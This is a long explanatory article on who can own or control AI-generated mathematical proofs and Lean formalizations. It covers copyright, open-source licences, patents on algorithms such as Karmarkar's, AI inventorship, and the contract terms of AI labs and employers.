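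US judges have applied the doctrine to research. In *Ho v. Taflove* (2011), two researchers at Northwestern University accused colleagues of publishing equations, figures and text from the pair's mathematical model of how electrons behave. A federal appeals court held that the model was an idea. The researchers had not shown that it could be expressed differently, so they had no copyright claim over the equations, figures or text. The court did not decide who deserved credit for the model, and its ruling did not resolve any complaint of plagiarism.

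A long proof leaves its writer more freedom than a short one. Two mathematicians explaining the same 60-page argument will choose different examples, motivate the steps differently and put different material in appendices. Copyright can protect those choices, though another writer may still use every lemma and explain it in their own way. Diagrams also differ in how much freedom they leave. A chart of arrows between five named objects has few possible layouts, while a shaded drawing of a narrowing vortex involves many artistic decisions.

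### How much of a Lean file is expression

US law treats computer programs as literary works, and a Lean file fits the statutory definition of a program. But programmers have little choice about much of what a program contains. Many US courts therefore follow a method from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). They first separate a program's general ideas from its detailed code. Then they set aside anything dictated by efficiency, compatibility or common practice, along with anything already in the public domain, and compare what is left with the allegedly infringing program.

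Much of a Lean file would drop out at the second step. The five-line proof that the product of two odd numbers is odd, for example, could be shorter:

```
theorem odd_times_odd (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
    Odd (m * n) := hm.mul hn
```

The statement has not changed, because anyone who wants Lean to check this theorem using Mathlib's definition of an odd number has to write nearly the same thing. The proof now uses a result already in Mathlib instead of doing the algebra, but copyright does not protect that choice of method.

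The same distinction applies to larger projects. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) constructs many of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, from codes, lattices, algebras and finite geometries. Another programmer could construct the same groups in other ways, so the project involved many decisions. The decision to build a group from a lattice is mathematical, and anyone may copy it. Copyright could cover how a person divided the material into files, wrote the comments and arranged the code where several arrangements would have worked equally well.

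### The human author

A person must make those choices. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested this rule by asking the US Copyright Office to register a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", with his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The system had made the picture on its own, as Bomboy (2026) recounts in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The Office refused, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that the author of a copyrighted work must in the first instance be a human being.

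The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. The refusal sets no precedent, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) points out that the justices could still take up the question later. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* therefore goes a little far in saying that the refusal essentially extends the rule to the whole country. In practice, though, the Copyright Office applies the rule to every application, wherever the applicant lives.

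The case also left open the harder question of how much human involvement is enough for copyright, because Thaler had given up any argument that he was the author himself. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reports that people on both sides had urged the Supreme Court to clarify the status of substantially AI-generated works. Most mathematical papers written with AI fall into this category.

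Some proofs come close to Thaler's case. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of part of OpenAI's October release, reports that the accompanying notes describe the papers as the product of an unreleased internal model. That would make it awkward for OpenAI to argue later that its employees wrote them, although someone may have edited a particular paper. Anthropic's Riemann proof may be even closer. If models wrote nearly all of its Lean code, very little of that code can be copyrighted under US law.

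The work-for-hire doctrine doesn't give the companies copyright in AI-generated proofs. It makes an employer the legal author of what its employees write, so it determines who holds a copyright that a person's work has created. The appeals court rejected Thaler's attempt to apply it to a machine's output. US copyright law grants moral rights, such as the right to be named, only for certain works of visual art, so they would not cover a mathematical paper even if a person had written every word.

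The Copyright Office gave its view of mixed works in a January 2025 report. It concluded that prompts alone, with the tools then available, do not give a user enough control over the wording or image that comes out. A prompt mostly conveys ideas, and the same prompt can produce many different results. Trying again until a good one appears does not change this, in the Office's view, because the user is only rolling the dice again. A person can, however, hold copyright in:

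- their own text or drawing, if it is still recognisable in the output;
- a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated material;
- creative changes they make to that material.

Copyright then covers only the person's contribution. In 2023, for instance, the Office registered the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and the arrangement of its words and pictures, but not the individual pictures, which the AI system Midjourney had generated.

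Oddly, this can leave the most valuable human contribution to a mathematical project without copyright. Suppose Omar's prompt tells the model that the conjecture is probably false and suggests where to look for a counterexample. If he is right, his hint could be that contribution, and colleagues might well credit him for it, but it would earn him no copyright in the paper because a hint is an idea. He would still own the copyright in a dull page of background that he pasted into the prompt and the model left intact.

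### Britain, the European Union and China

British law is unusual in providing for works that have no human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated literary or artistic work is the person who undertook "the arrangements necessary" for creating it. The copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year the work was made. The author has no moral right to be named or to object to distortions, so on this point the answer to theHigherGeometer is the same in Britain as in the United States.

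It is not clear who makes the arrangements for a proof. OpenAI trained the model that proved Navier–Stokes, paid for the computing and directed the agents, so it would be the obvious candidate for that paper. But when a mathematician prompts a commercial model, both the mathematician and the company have a claim. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), an English judge held at first instance that the designer of a computer pool game, not the player, was the author of the images that appeared during play. A mathematician who designs a detailed prompt contributes more than the player did, but the case shows that the person using the software isn't automatically the author.

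A deeper problem with section 9(3) is also that copyright in a literary work requires originality, which the Court of Appeal in *THJ Systems v. Sheridan* (2023) described as the author's own intellectual creation, expressed through free and creative choices. If no person made such choices, it is hard to see how a computer-generated text could pass the test. In December 2024 the government consulted on removing this protection unless it saw evidence of the protection's value, and it still favoured removal in its March 2026 report on copyright and AI. The section stays in force until Parliament changes it.

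The EU has no equivalent. Its Court of Justice requires a work to reflect its author's personality through free and creative choices, which in practice means a human author. In 2023 a court in Prague refused to protect an image generated with OpenAI's DALL-E, partly because the claimant offered little proof of having written the prompt. A purely AI-generated paper would probably be denied protection too, and a person's additions to it would qualify separately.

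Chinese courts have been more willing to protect AI-generated work. In 2019 a court in Shenzhen protected a stock-market report generated by Tencent's Dreamwriter software, and treated Tencent as the owner because its staff had chosen the data, the templates and the conditions that triggered an article. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected an image made with the AI system Stable Diffusion, because the user had made original choices in repeatedly adjusting the prompts and settings. But in 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused protection for AI-generated pictures of a chair when the claimant could not document a comparable process. A mathematician relying on these cases should therefore keep the prompts and drafts. Those records may not be enough, because the judges were looking for choices about expression, and most mathematical prompts are about what to prove.

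Each country applies its own law to copying that happens there. In principle, reprinting an AI-generated paper could be lawful in Boston but infringe copyright in London.

### Two papers about one proof

Suppose the lab's model writes a 60-page paper. Omar corrects some misprints, adds three references, renames a lemma and writes a half-page introduction. United States copyright law protects the introduction, but his other changes are probably too slight to qualify. A website could remove the introduction and reprint the model's 60 pages without infringing anyone's copyright. Reprinting them under a new author's name would still be plagiarism.

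The position would be similar in the EU. In Britain the lab might claim copyright in the remaining pages for 50 years under section 9(3), and in China it might try to show that its staff had shaped the text. Omar could strengthen his claim anywhere by reorganising the argument, cutting digressions and writing his own explanations, but that would be more than light editing.

Ravi instead reads the model's paper until he understands it, then writes a 25-page account with his own examples and drawings. Copyright protects his text in all four places, but not the shorter argument he found for the middle section. Petra could read his paper and publish her own explanation of that argument without legally owing him anything, though as a scholar she would have to cite him.

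Many real papers fall between these two cases. If Ravi had edited the model's text sentence by sentence, he would own the copyright in his changes but not in the wording he kept. A reader with only the finished paper could not tell which was which, and after a few months Ravi might not remember.

Copyright's test of originality is also much easier to pass than a mathematician's, since it requires only independent work and a small amount of creativity in the expression. Ben Green said there was no human originality in the simplified proof about Landau–Siegel zeros that he obtained from Astra. If he explained that proof in his own words, copyright could still protect his text, but it could not protect the model's original argument, even though the argument took far more mathematical ingenuity.

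### Does formalizing a paper copy it?

In October 2026, Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, released a formalization of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of these groups, and its proof is often called the longest in mathematics. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original argument fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Over 24 days, staff directed dozens of AI agents in rewriting it as about 43.1 million lines of Lean code. Most of the original articles are recent enough to be in copyright, and journals or publishers own many of those copyrights.

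For copyright purposes, formalizing a written proof is unlike translating a novel. Translating a novel without permission infringes its copyright because the translation keeps the characters, scenes and dialogue, which are expression. A formalization discards the proof's sentences and keeps its definitions, statements and logical steps, which section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act leaves free. The two can sound alike because the Act gives copyright owners control over derivative works, which include any form in which a work may be "recast, transformed, or adapted". The notes for *Chandra-Furst-Lipton*, a Lean project on Reservoir, use similar wording, describing formalization as a process in which source material "is transformed into definitions" in a formal system.

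The size of the code supports this view. The code has nearly 2,900 lines of Lean for each page of the original proof, so most of it must be detail that the mathematicians never wrote down. Axiom also reports 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, where the agents could not simply follow the printed argument. The largest involves the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

A publisher could best reply that copyright can protect a work's structure as well as its exact words. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, says that the code follows the first-generation proof, and it lists 715 papers and books. But logic largely determines the order of a proof, since a lemma has to come before the theorem that uses it. The publisher would need to find structure that the original author chose to help explain the proof and that the code kept.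 This argument seems unlikely to succeed across much of the project.

Other materials around a formalization carry more copyright risk than the Lean code itself. Axiom gave its agents an initial blueprint, organised by the statements each source supplied. A blueprint or code comment that reproduces paragraphs from an article copies expression, whether or not the Lean code does. Making digital copies of the articles for the agents to read is a separate act of copying, and raises some of the same questions as copying papers to train models.

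Google DeepMind has done something similar on a much larger scale. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) reports that by 5 December an outside survey had counted 27,939 formalized papers, mostly from arXiv. The project's website, *Formal Papers*, shows statements from the sources beside their Lean versions. arXiv's default licence lets arXiv distribute a paper but does not let others republish it, so DeepMind needs another justification for any wording it reproduces. The merger doctrine would cover many theorem statements, and a short quotation for comparison has a good chance of qualifying as fair use in the United States. Copying whole introductions would be much harder to defend.

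The same difference matters to authors who formalize their own work. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) describes a tool that turns a paper's source file into Lean and also returns a revised, annotated version of the paper. An author who has signed the copyright over to a journal can publish the Lean code without much worry, but may need the journal's permission to publish the revised paper because it contains the journal's text.

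Axiom's second large project tests the distinction in practice. In November, Axiom formalized the Stacks Project, an open-source reference work on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* gives the work's length as roughly 7,500 pages and the code's as some 16 million lines. The original text is under the GNU Free Documentation License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same licence. If the Lean code were a modified version, Axiom would have to release it under that licence, which is incompatible with Mathlib's. Yet Axiom hopes to move much of the code into Mathlib, which already includes formal versions of many Stacks results. The people running these libraries evidently regard formalization as using the mathematics without copying the text. That view does not bind courts, but it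 would be strong evidence of how the field understands its own practice.

### What the licences can enforce

A copyright licence permits something that the owner could otherwise forbid. Mathlib and Lean itself both use the Apache License 2.0. This licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the code if they pass on the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. CSLib, a newer library, has the same licence, according to Ecosyste.ms' *The Lean Computer Science Library (CSLib)*, and Google DeepMind chose it for the Formal Papers. These terms suit mathematicians who build on each other's code. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives Mathlib's large stock of verified results as the main reason for using Lean.

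People wrote most of Mathlib, so copyright backs its licence. Someone who copied a substantial, original part and removed the contributors' names could face an infringement claim. A US appeals court confirmed in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that the owner of open-source code can enforce attribution conditions through copyright. Merely importing Mathlib into a proof, by contrast, is ordinary use.

OpenAI put its October papers on GitHub, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counted some Lean code with about 45% of them. Axiom's project page links to a GitHub repository for the code and gives a citation format that names 31 contributors. A request for citation concerns scholarly credit, while a repository's licence sets the legal terms for using the code. If a public repository has no licence, GitHub's terms let other users view it and copy it within the site, but give them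 no general permission to reuse the code.

That silence matters only if there is a copyright to license. Axiom's agents averaged about 1.8 million lines a day, or 58,000 for each of the 31 people named. Nobody could have written or even read that much, so human expression can account for only a tiny part of the code. The contributors may have a claim to the overall organisation, or to files they wrote themselves. Axiom's *Stacks Project in Lean* separates code that a person has checked and brought up to Mathlib's standards from code that agents wrote and nobody has reviewed, which makes such a claim easier to assess. A person might become the author of a file by rewriting it, but not just by checking it.

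Even a short formalization can contain little human expression. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, provides basic prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that is self-contained apart from Mathlib. A user who follows the guide supplies the paper and someone else's prompts, and so has very little part in writing the code.

Suppose Petra takes 10,000 lines of purely AI-written Lean, deletes the Apache notice and sells the result. In the United States, she has infringed no copyright in those lines. The lab could try a contract claim if she had agreed to its terms, but the contract would not bind a stranger who received the code from her. American courts also disagree about whether to enforce contracts that restrict the copying of material in which the claimant owns no copyright. One appeals court enforced such terms for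 a telephone directory in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), while another rejected a similar claim over song lyrics in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022).

An Apache licence on AI-generated code is still useful. It covers any parts that people wrote, reassures users in countries where copyright might exist, and includes permission to use the contributors' relevant patents. But it cannot guarantee that the lab's name stays on the code. A company that wants firm control has to keep the code private. When DeepMind announced its Cohen–Lenstra papers in December, Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reported that the company had not yet released the Lean files.

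### What a journal receives

Many journals ask authors to transfer their copyright before publication, and others ask for an exclusive licence. Authors can transfer only the rights they own. Ravi can transfer the copyright in his whole text, but in the United States Omar can transfer almost nothing beyond the copyright in his half-page introduction, even if the form he signs refers to the entire article.

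Publishing agreements usually include a promise that the author owns the copyright and has the right to transfer it. If Omar signs one without mentioning the model, his promise may be untrue. He could avoid this by identifying the AI-generated parts and transferring whatever rights exist in the rest. Following a journal's rules on naming AI as an author would not create a copyright.

The journal would discover the gap if it tried to enforce its rights. The owner of a work first published in the United States normally has to apply for registration and receive a decision before suing for infringement. The Copyright Office expects applicants to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from the claim. The journal could then sue over Omar's introduction, but not over the proof. In Britain it would have slightly more protection, because publishers there hold a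 separate 25-year right in the typographical layout of their editions. The journal could use that right to stop someone from photocopying its pages, but not from retyping the text.

Many open-access journals publish under the Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone reuse a paper if they credit its authors. The licence applies only where permission is legally necessary, so it cannot require anyone to credit the source of text that copyright does not protect. A mathematician who reuses the argument should still cite the source, because scholarly custom requires it.

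## Patents on methods that come out of a proof

Copyright does not protect the method in a proof, so a company that wants to own the method needs a patent. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for up to 20 years from the application date. Unlike copyright, it applies even to someone who made the same invention independently. In return, the applicant must describe the invention publicly and show that it is new and would not have been obvious to a specialist.

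It also has to be the kind of thing that patents cover, and a theorem is not, because it is a fact about abstract objects. A practical method that relies on the theorem may qualify. Suppose the proof that Omar's lab posted on 5 March contains a fast algorithm for calculating with certain curves, and that a radio receiver can use it to repair messages damaged by noise. The lab's prospects improve as its claim becomes more practical:

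| What the lab claims | United States | Britain and the European Patent Office |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem | Not eligible | Excluded |
| The algorithm, carried out by hand | Not eligible | Excluded |
| The algorithm on an ordinary computer | Probably not eligible | Eligible, but probably not inventive |
| A receiver that uses the algorithm to correct errors | Possibly eligible | Eligible, and the algorithm can count as inventive |

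### The test in the United States

US courts do not allow patents on laws of nature, natural phenomena or abstract ideas, and they treat mathematics as an abstract idea. In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the US Supreme Court rejected a patent on a method of converting numbers from one computer format to another. The first stores each decimal digit separately, so 53 becomes 0101 0011, and the second, pure binary, stores the whole number as 110101. The conversion formula had no substantial practical use outside a digital computer, so the court reasoned that a patent on using it in a computer would "wholly pre-empt the mathematical formula".

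Applicants could not escape this rule just by limiting their claims to one industry. *Parker v. Flook* (1978) concerned a method that used a formula to update alarm limits, the readings at which a chemical process sets off an alarm. The Supreme Court acknowledged that the claims did not cover every use of the formula, but it refused the patent because the formula was the only new part. Three years later, in *Diamond v. Diehr*, it allowed a patent on a process for curing rubber in which a computer repeatedly recalculated the curing time from a well-known equation and opened the press at the right moment. According to Midpage's *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank Int'l*, the difference is that a computer-implemented process can qualify if it improves a technological process.

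The current test comes from *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), a case about reducing the risk that one party to a financial deal fails to pay. Arner, Cook and Gramenopoulos (2014) describe how the court applied its two steps:

1. Decide whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is not, it passes.
2. If it is, look in the rest of the claim for an "inventive concept" that amounts to significantly more than the idea itself.

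Alice claimed the method, a computer system for carrying it out and a storage medium containing the program. All three claims failed because an ordinary computer added nothing inventive. The lab's algorithm would probably fail for the same reason if the lab claimed it on an ordinary computer. For the receiver, the lab could argue at the first step that its claim is directed to better radio equipment. The outcome would be hard to predict, because a federal trial judge accepted a patent on error-correcting codes in *Caltech v. Hughes* (2014), but an appeals court rejected one on encoding images in *RecogniCorp v. Nintendo* (2017).

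The US patent office has recently been more generous than the courts. In *Ex parte Desjardins*, it accepted a method for training an AI model on new tasks without making it forget old ones. Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* reports that the improvement to the model itself decided the case. By contrast, in *Recentive v. Fox*, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, rejected claims that merely applied established machine learning to new data. Holland & Knight's *Top Section 101 Patent Eligibility Stories of 2025* (2025) ranks that case first. Vakil and Wray (2026), in *Patent Eligibility Faces Widening Gap Between USPTO, Courts*, warned in January that the courts might not follow the office.

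The courts have shown little sign of doing so. In September the Federal Circuit reversed a lower court and rejected claims to a way of calculating profitability (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible*). On 16 November the Supreme Court denied two petitions that challenged the Federal Circuit's approach (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*). A lab could therefore obtain a patent on a mathematical method and lose it the first time it sued for infringement.

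### Mathematical methods "as such" in Europe

The European Patent Convention lists mathematical methods and computer programs among the things that are not inventions, but excludes them only "as such". Boult Wade Tennant's *UK IPO releases updated guidance on excluded subject matter* notes that the UK Patents Act does the same. The European Patent Office takes "as such" to mean that a claim avoids the exclusion if it involves any hardware, however ordinary. It considers the mathematics later, when it assesses whether there is an inventive step.

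Britain followed a stricter approach for almost 20 years, until the UK Supreme Court's *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) replaced it on 11 February. The applicant had designed a system that uses a neural network to recommend music and other files likely to produce a similar emotional response. The court held that a neural network is a computer program, but that the claims still described an invention because the network has to run on hardware. The UK Intellectual Property Office (UKIPO) set out the new procedure in July, in *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026). Its examiners now take three steps:

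1. Check whether the claim involves any technical means, such as a computer.
2. Identify the features that contribute to the technical character of the invention as a whole.
3. Decide whether the invention is new and, counting only those features, whether it is inventive.

The lab's algorithm, run on an ordinary computer, passes the first step easily. If it only produces numbers, however, it is disregarded at the second step, and the ordinary computer that remains is not inventive. In the receiver, the same algorithm helps solve the technical problem of noise, so it counts at the second step. The Supreme Court also saw no legal difference between instructions written by people and those generated by computers, so whether AI produced an algorithm does not affect its eligibility.

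The second step is still unsettled in Britain. The Supreme Court left the UKIPO to apply it to the file-recommendation system, and according to CMS's *UK patent practice note about search and examination*, the case has been re-examined and is awaiting a hearing. In an early decision on virtual dial gauges for ships, the hearing officer reasoned through this step very differently from the examiner, according to Lewis Silkin's *Charting a new course* (2026).

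### AT&T's patent on Karmarkar's algorithm

Linear programming finds the cheapest or most profitable way to divide limited resources. Suppose a telephone company must carry 100 units of traffic on two lines. The first costs $1 a unit but can take only 70 units, and the second costs $3 a unit. If the first line carries x units, the total cost in dollars is:

```
x + 3(100 − x) = 300 − 2x
```

The company should fill the first line, at a total cost of $160. With thousands of lines, the possible choices form a many-sided solid in a space of many dimensions, and there is always a best choice at one of its corners. The standard technique, the simplex method, moves from corner to corner. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar of AT&T Bell Laboratories published a method that cuts through the interior instead. In the example, it could start at x = 35 and cover nine-tenths of the remaining distance at each step:

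| Step | x | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 35 | $230 |
| 1 | 66.5 | $167 |
| 2 | 69.65 | $160.70 |
| 3 | 69.965 | $160.07 |

Before each step, Karmarkar's method rescales the solid so that the current point lies near its centre, which leaves room for a long step.

AT&T obtained a US patent on the method in May 1988. The first claim in Karmarkar's *Methods and apparatus for efficient resource allocation* covers using the procedure to divide telephone facilities among subscribers and then allocating them accordingly. Other claims cover factories and data processing. Karmarkar stated that uses in "computation research, algorithm research, or linear algebra research" were not part of the invention. The patent office probably allowed the patent because it was drafted this way. After *Diehr*, it was much safer to claim a better way of running a telephone network than a way of solving equations.

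One broader claim covered a program for a general-purpose computer that finds the best solution by moving through the interior. The claim mentions no telephone lines or other physical resources, and would be vulnerable under *Alice* today.

Shanno (2012), in *Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?*, describes how AT&T tried to use the patent. In 1989 he and two colleagues presented results in which their program outperformed KORBX, AT&T's multimillion-dollar package. AT&T then wrote that it encouraged their research but that they could not sell the program, because it owned the patent on all such algorithms. Shanno considered the claim ridiculous. Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick had devoted a chapter of a 1968 book to interior-point algorithms, and by 1985 other researchers had shown that Karmarkar's algorithm was a special case of Fiacco and McCormick's method.

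Shanno's lawyer warned that challenging the patent would be very expensive, so the three accepted a licence. The licence proved unworkable, and they shut their company. They joined CPLEX and helped produce its interior-point program, which CPLEX called a "barrier" code to stay outside the patent's wording. As far as Shanno knows, AT&T never tried to enforce the patent again, and it has since expired. A member of AT&T's team also told him that KORBX used a different interior method, which I. Dikin had published in 1967.

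Shanno was AT&T's competitor and gives only his side of the negotiations, but the earlier publications support his main point. The patent names Karmarkar as the sole inventor, while Shanno gives scholarly credit for interior-point methods to Fiacco and McCormick. AT&T's claim to the whole field was weak, but it still put pressure on a small company that could not afford to contest it.

### Who invents an algorithm that AI finds?

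AlphaTensor, an AI system from Google DeepMind (2022), searched for faster ways to multiply matrices by treating the search as a single-player game. It was not given any existing algorithms, but it rediscovered Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that needs 47 in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

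AlphaTensor cannot be the legal inventor. Thaler applied for patents that named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that only a natural person can be an inventor, the same rule that Thaler's copyright case established for authors. The UK Supreme Court also held in 2023 that an inventor must be a natural person.

It is less clear whether the researchers could name themselves as inventors. Under US law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention, meaning they formed "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) restated this test in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which took effect that November. The guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, even though it may "generate ideas". The USPTO's 2024 guidance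 had assessed a person's contribution with a test for joint inventors, which included whether the contribution was significant. The office now uses that test only when more than one person is involved. Rich and Borella (2025) see the change as one of emphasis, since both versions rely on the same court decisions.

The researchers' best argument that they are inventors is that scientists often discover an invention by experiment. In *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991), the Federal Circuit accepted that a gene's inventor might not conceive of it until isolating it. AlphaTensor's designers could similarly say they conceived of the algorithm when they saw and understood the result. But conception requires a particular solution, and a request for a faster algorithm is only a goal. Checking an already complete idea does not make someone an inventor either. *Thaler v. Vidal* left open whether such researchers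 count as inventors, because Thaler said he had contributed nothing to the conception.

The USPTO presumes that applicants have named the right people, so a dispute over inventorship is most likely to arise when a company sues for infringement. If a lab had publicly credited its model with an algorithm as fully as Bubeck credited a model with the Navier–Stokes proof, it would struggle to show that an employee had conceived the algorithm. Omar would be in a stronger position if he had suggested the central idea and left the system to work out routine details. That suggestion could make him an inventor, although it would not earn him copyright.

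A lab would find it easier to patent the system that searches for algorithms than the algorithms it finds, because the lab's engineers can show how they designed the system. A limited search found no patent application on AlphaTensor's matrix algorithms, but one may exist.

### When publication blocks a patent

Patent examiners judge whether an invention is new by comparing it with prior art, which is anything available to the public before the application is filed. A published proof can therefore prevent anyone from patenting a method it contains, even if nobody has noticed the method's practical use. To defeat a claim for lack of novelty, a single source must disclose every feature, explicitly or implicitly, and allow a specialist to carry out the method. A readable paper would usually do this, but it would be easier to dispute whether the 17 million lines of Lean in the Riemann proof do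 so for any algorithm they contain.

A lab can also block its own patent by publishing before it applies. When Omar's lab posted its proof on 5 March, it lost the chance to patent in Europe anything the proof disclosed, because Europe has no general grace period. In the United States an inventor has a year after publishing to apply, so the lab has until the following 5 March. US law disregards someone else's later publication of the same material, but the USPTO applies that exception narrowly, so any variation that appears only in Petra's paper of 9 March could count against the lab.

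AT&T nearly missed the American deadline. Karmarkar presented his paper on 30 April 1984, and the European Patent Office's *Method and Apparatus for Efficient Resource Allocation* (1990) dates the US application to 19 April 1985, 11 days before the one-year limit. The paper already counted as prior art in Europe, but the European Patent Office still granted a patent for Belgium, France and Italy in October 1990. In principle, that patent had to rest on something the paper had not disclosed, such as a particular technical use.

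Naming an AI as the inventor can also cause a problem with filing dates. Applicants who file abroad first can usually keep their foreign filing date for a US application made within a year. South Africa granted Thaler a patent in 2021 that named the AI system DABUS as the inventor, but the USPTO does not accept the date of a foreign application whose only named inventor is an AI. Papers published between the two filings could then count as prior art against the US application.

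Under the same rules, OpenAI can no longer get a European patent on the methods disclosed in its October papers. In the United States, it has until 6 October 2027 to apply, if it can name a human inventor. Competitors cannot patent those methods, but they could still patent a new and non-obvious technical use of one. A lab that wants a European patent has to apply before it discloses the method.

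It is too early to tell from public records whether labs are seeking patents on their 2026 results. Patent offices normally keep applications confidential for 18 months, so one filed on the day of the October release would not usually appear until April 2028.

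## Contracts, employers and unpublished results

A contract can control what people do with a proof even when nobody holds a copyright or patent in it. A contract binds only those who agree to it, so an AI lab's terms can't stop someone who never accepted them from using a proof found on a public website. But mathematicians accept a contract whenever they open an account with an AI lab, and most have another with their employer.

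### What the terms of service provide

Individuals accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) or Google's general terms (2026), which took effect on 30 July. Organisations agree to business terms, such as Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* or OpenAI's May 2025 agreement. OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026) cover teachers in schools and universities. People who connect their own software to Google's models also accept Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024).

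| Terms | Rights in output | If two users get the same output | Barred uses | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | User gets any rights OpenAI has | Each user's rights cover only their own output | Calling output human-made; developing competing models | No general promise |
| OpenAI, business | Customer gets any rights OpenAI has | Each customer's rights cover only its own output | Developing competing models, with some exceptions | Mutual duty, except for what OpenAI develops independently |
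| OpenAI, teachers | Teacher gets any rights OpenAI has | Each teacher's rights cover only their own output | Calling output human-made; developing competing models; work unrelated to teaching | School may read, change or delete content |
| Anthropic, individuals | User gets any rights Anthropic has, if they keep to the terms | No specific rule | Deceiving people; developing competing products or models | No general promise |
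| Anthropic, business | Customer gets any rights Anthropic has, if it keeps to the terms | No specific rule | Developing competing products or models | Customer's content is confidential, except for what Anthropic develops independently |
| Google, individuals | Google "won't claim ownership" | No specific rule | Calling output human-made; developing AI models of any kind | No general promise |
| Google, Gemini API | Google "won't claim ownership" | Google may give others the same content | Developing competing models | Free users should not submit confidential material |

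OpenAI and Anthropic both transfer their rights, "if any", in the output. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, found those words still in OpenAI's business agreement in August 2026. The words matter because a lab has no US copyright to transfer in a paper its model wrote on its own.

The transfer could matter more in Britain, where section 9(3) might make the lab the author of a computer-generated paper. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply there too, would pass that copyright to the user. Google's promise not to claim ownership protects the user against a claim by Google, but does not clearly give them a copyright to enforce against anyone else.

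None of these terms gives the first user to obtain a proof any right over a user who later obtains the same one. If both teams that solved the unclonable encryption problem in July were working under OpenAI's standard terms, each owned its own output and neither could use the contract against the other. In a later version of the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google explicitly reserves the right to generate the same content for others.

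The bans on competing models affect mathematics because proofs are useful training material. A lab that trained its next model on proofs its staff had obtained from OpenAI's models would probably break OpenAI's terms. Google's general terms are broader and would prohibit a mathematician from training even a small, non-commercial theorem prover on Gemini's proofs. Once a proof is public, though, someone who never accepted the terms can train on it without breaking them.

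OpenAI and Google also forbid individual users from presenting AI output as human work, so a mathematician who hides a model's role in a proof may break a contract as well as a scholarly norm. The company could close the account, but other mathematicians could not enforce the rule. Google's terms give third parties no legal rights.

Experimental products can have stricter terms. Under Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, a customer may not show the output to a third party without Google's permission, which would rule out publishing a proof or emailing it to a colleague. Google exempts paid previews, a list of named models and Co-Scientist, its AI system for generating research proposals. Co-Scientist's users must instead review and meaningfully modify what it produces, and may not use it in ways that violate a journal's or university's integrity policies, so breaking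 a journal's rule on AI can also breach a contract with Google.

Contracts also decide who pays if a proof infringes someone else's rights. Under the November update of its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI agrees to cover claims against its business customers over output, but not if they have modified the output or combined it with other companies' products. An edited paper, or a Lean file that relies on Mathlib, could fall outside that protection. Anthropic excludes claims about using a patented invention that appears in the output.

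Administrators of ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities, may be able to read, share and remove what staff write in it. OpenAI limits teachers' accounts to educational work such as lesson planning and assessment, so a research project probably doesn't qualify. A professor with a teacher's account would also have to settle any dispute over the content with the university.

### What employers and universities can claim

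Employers could limit a mathematician's credit long before AI. William Gosset developed a way to draw reliable conclusions from small samples while working at the Guinness brewery in Dublin, which restricted what its staff could publish. His 1908 paper therefore appeared under the name "Student", and statisticians still call the method Student's t-test. Guinness could restrict Gosset because it employed him, even though it did not own the mathematics.

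Universities usually allow more freedom. In the United States, the work-for-hire doctrine might give a university the copyright in its professors' papers, but most universities let the professors keep it. They are more interested in patents and commonly require staff to hand over the rights to inventions made in their jobs or with university resources. British law gives an employer any invention an employee makes in the course of normal duties, if those duties could reasonably be expected to produce one.

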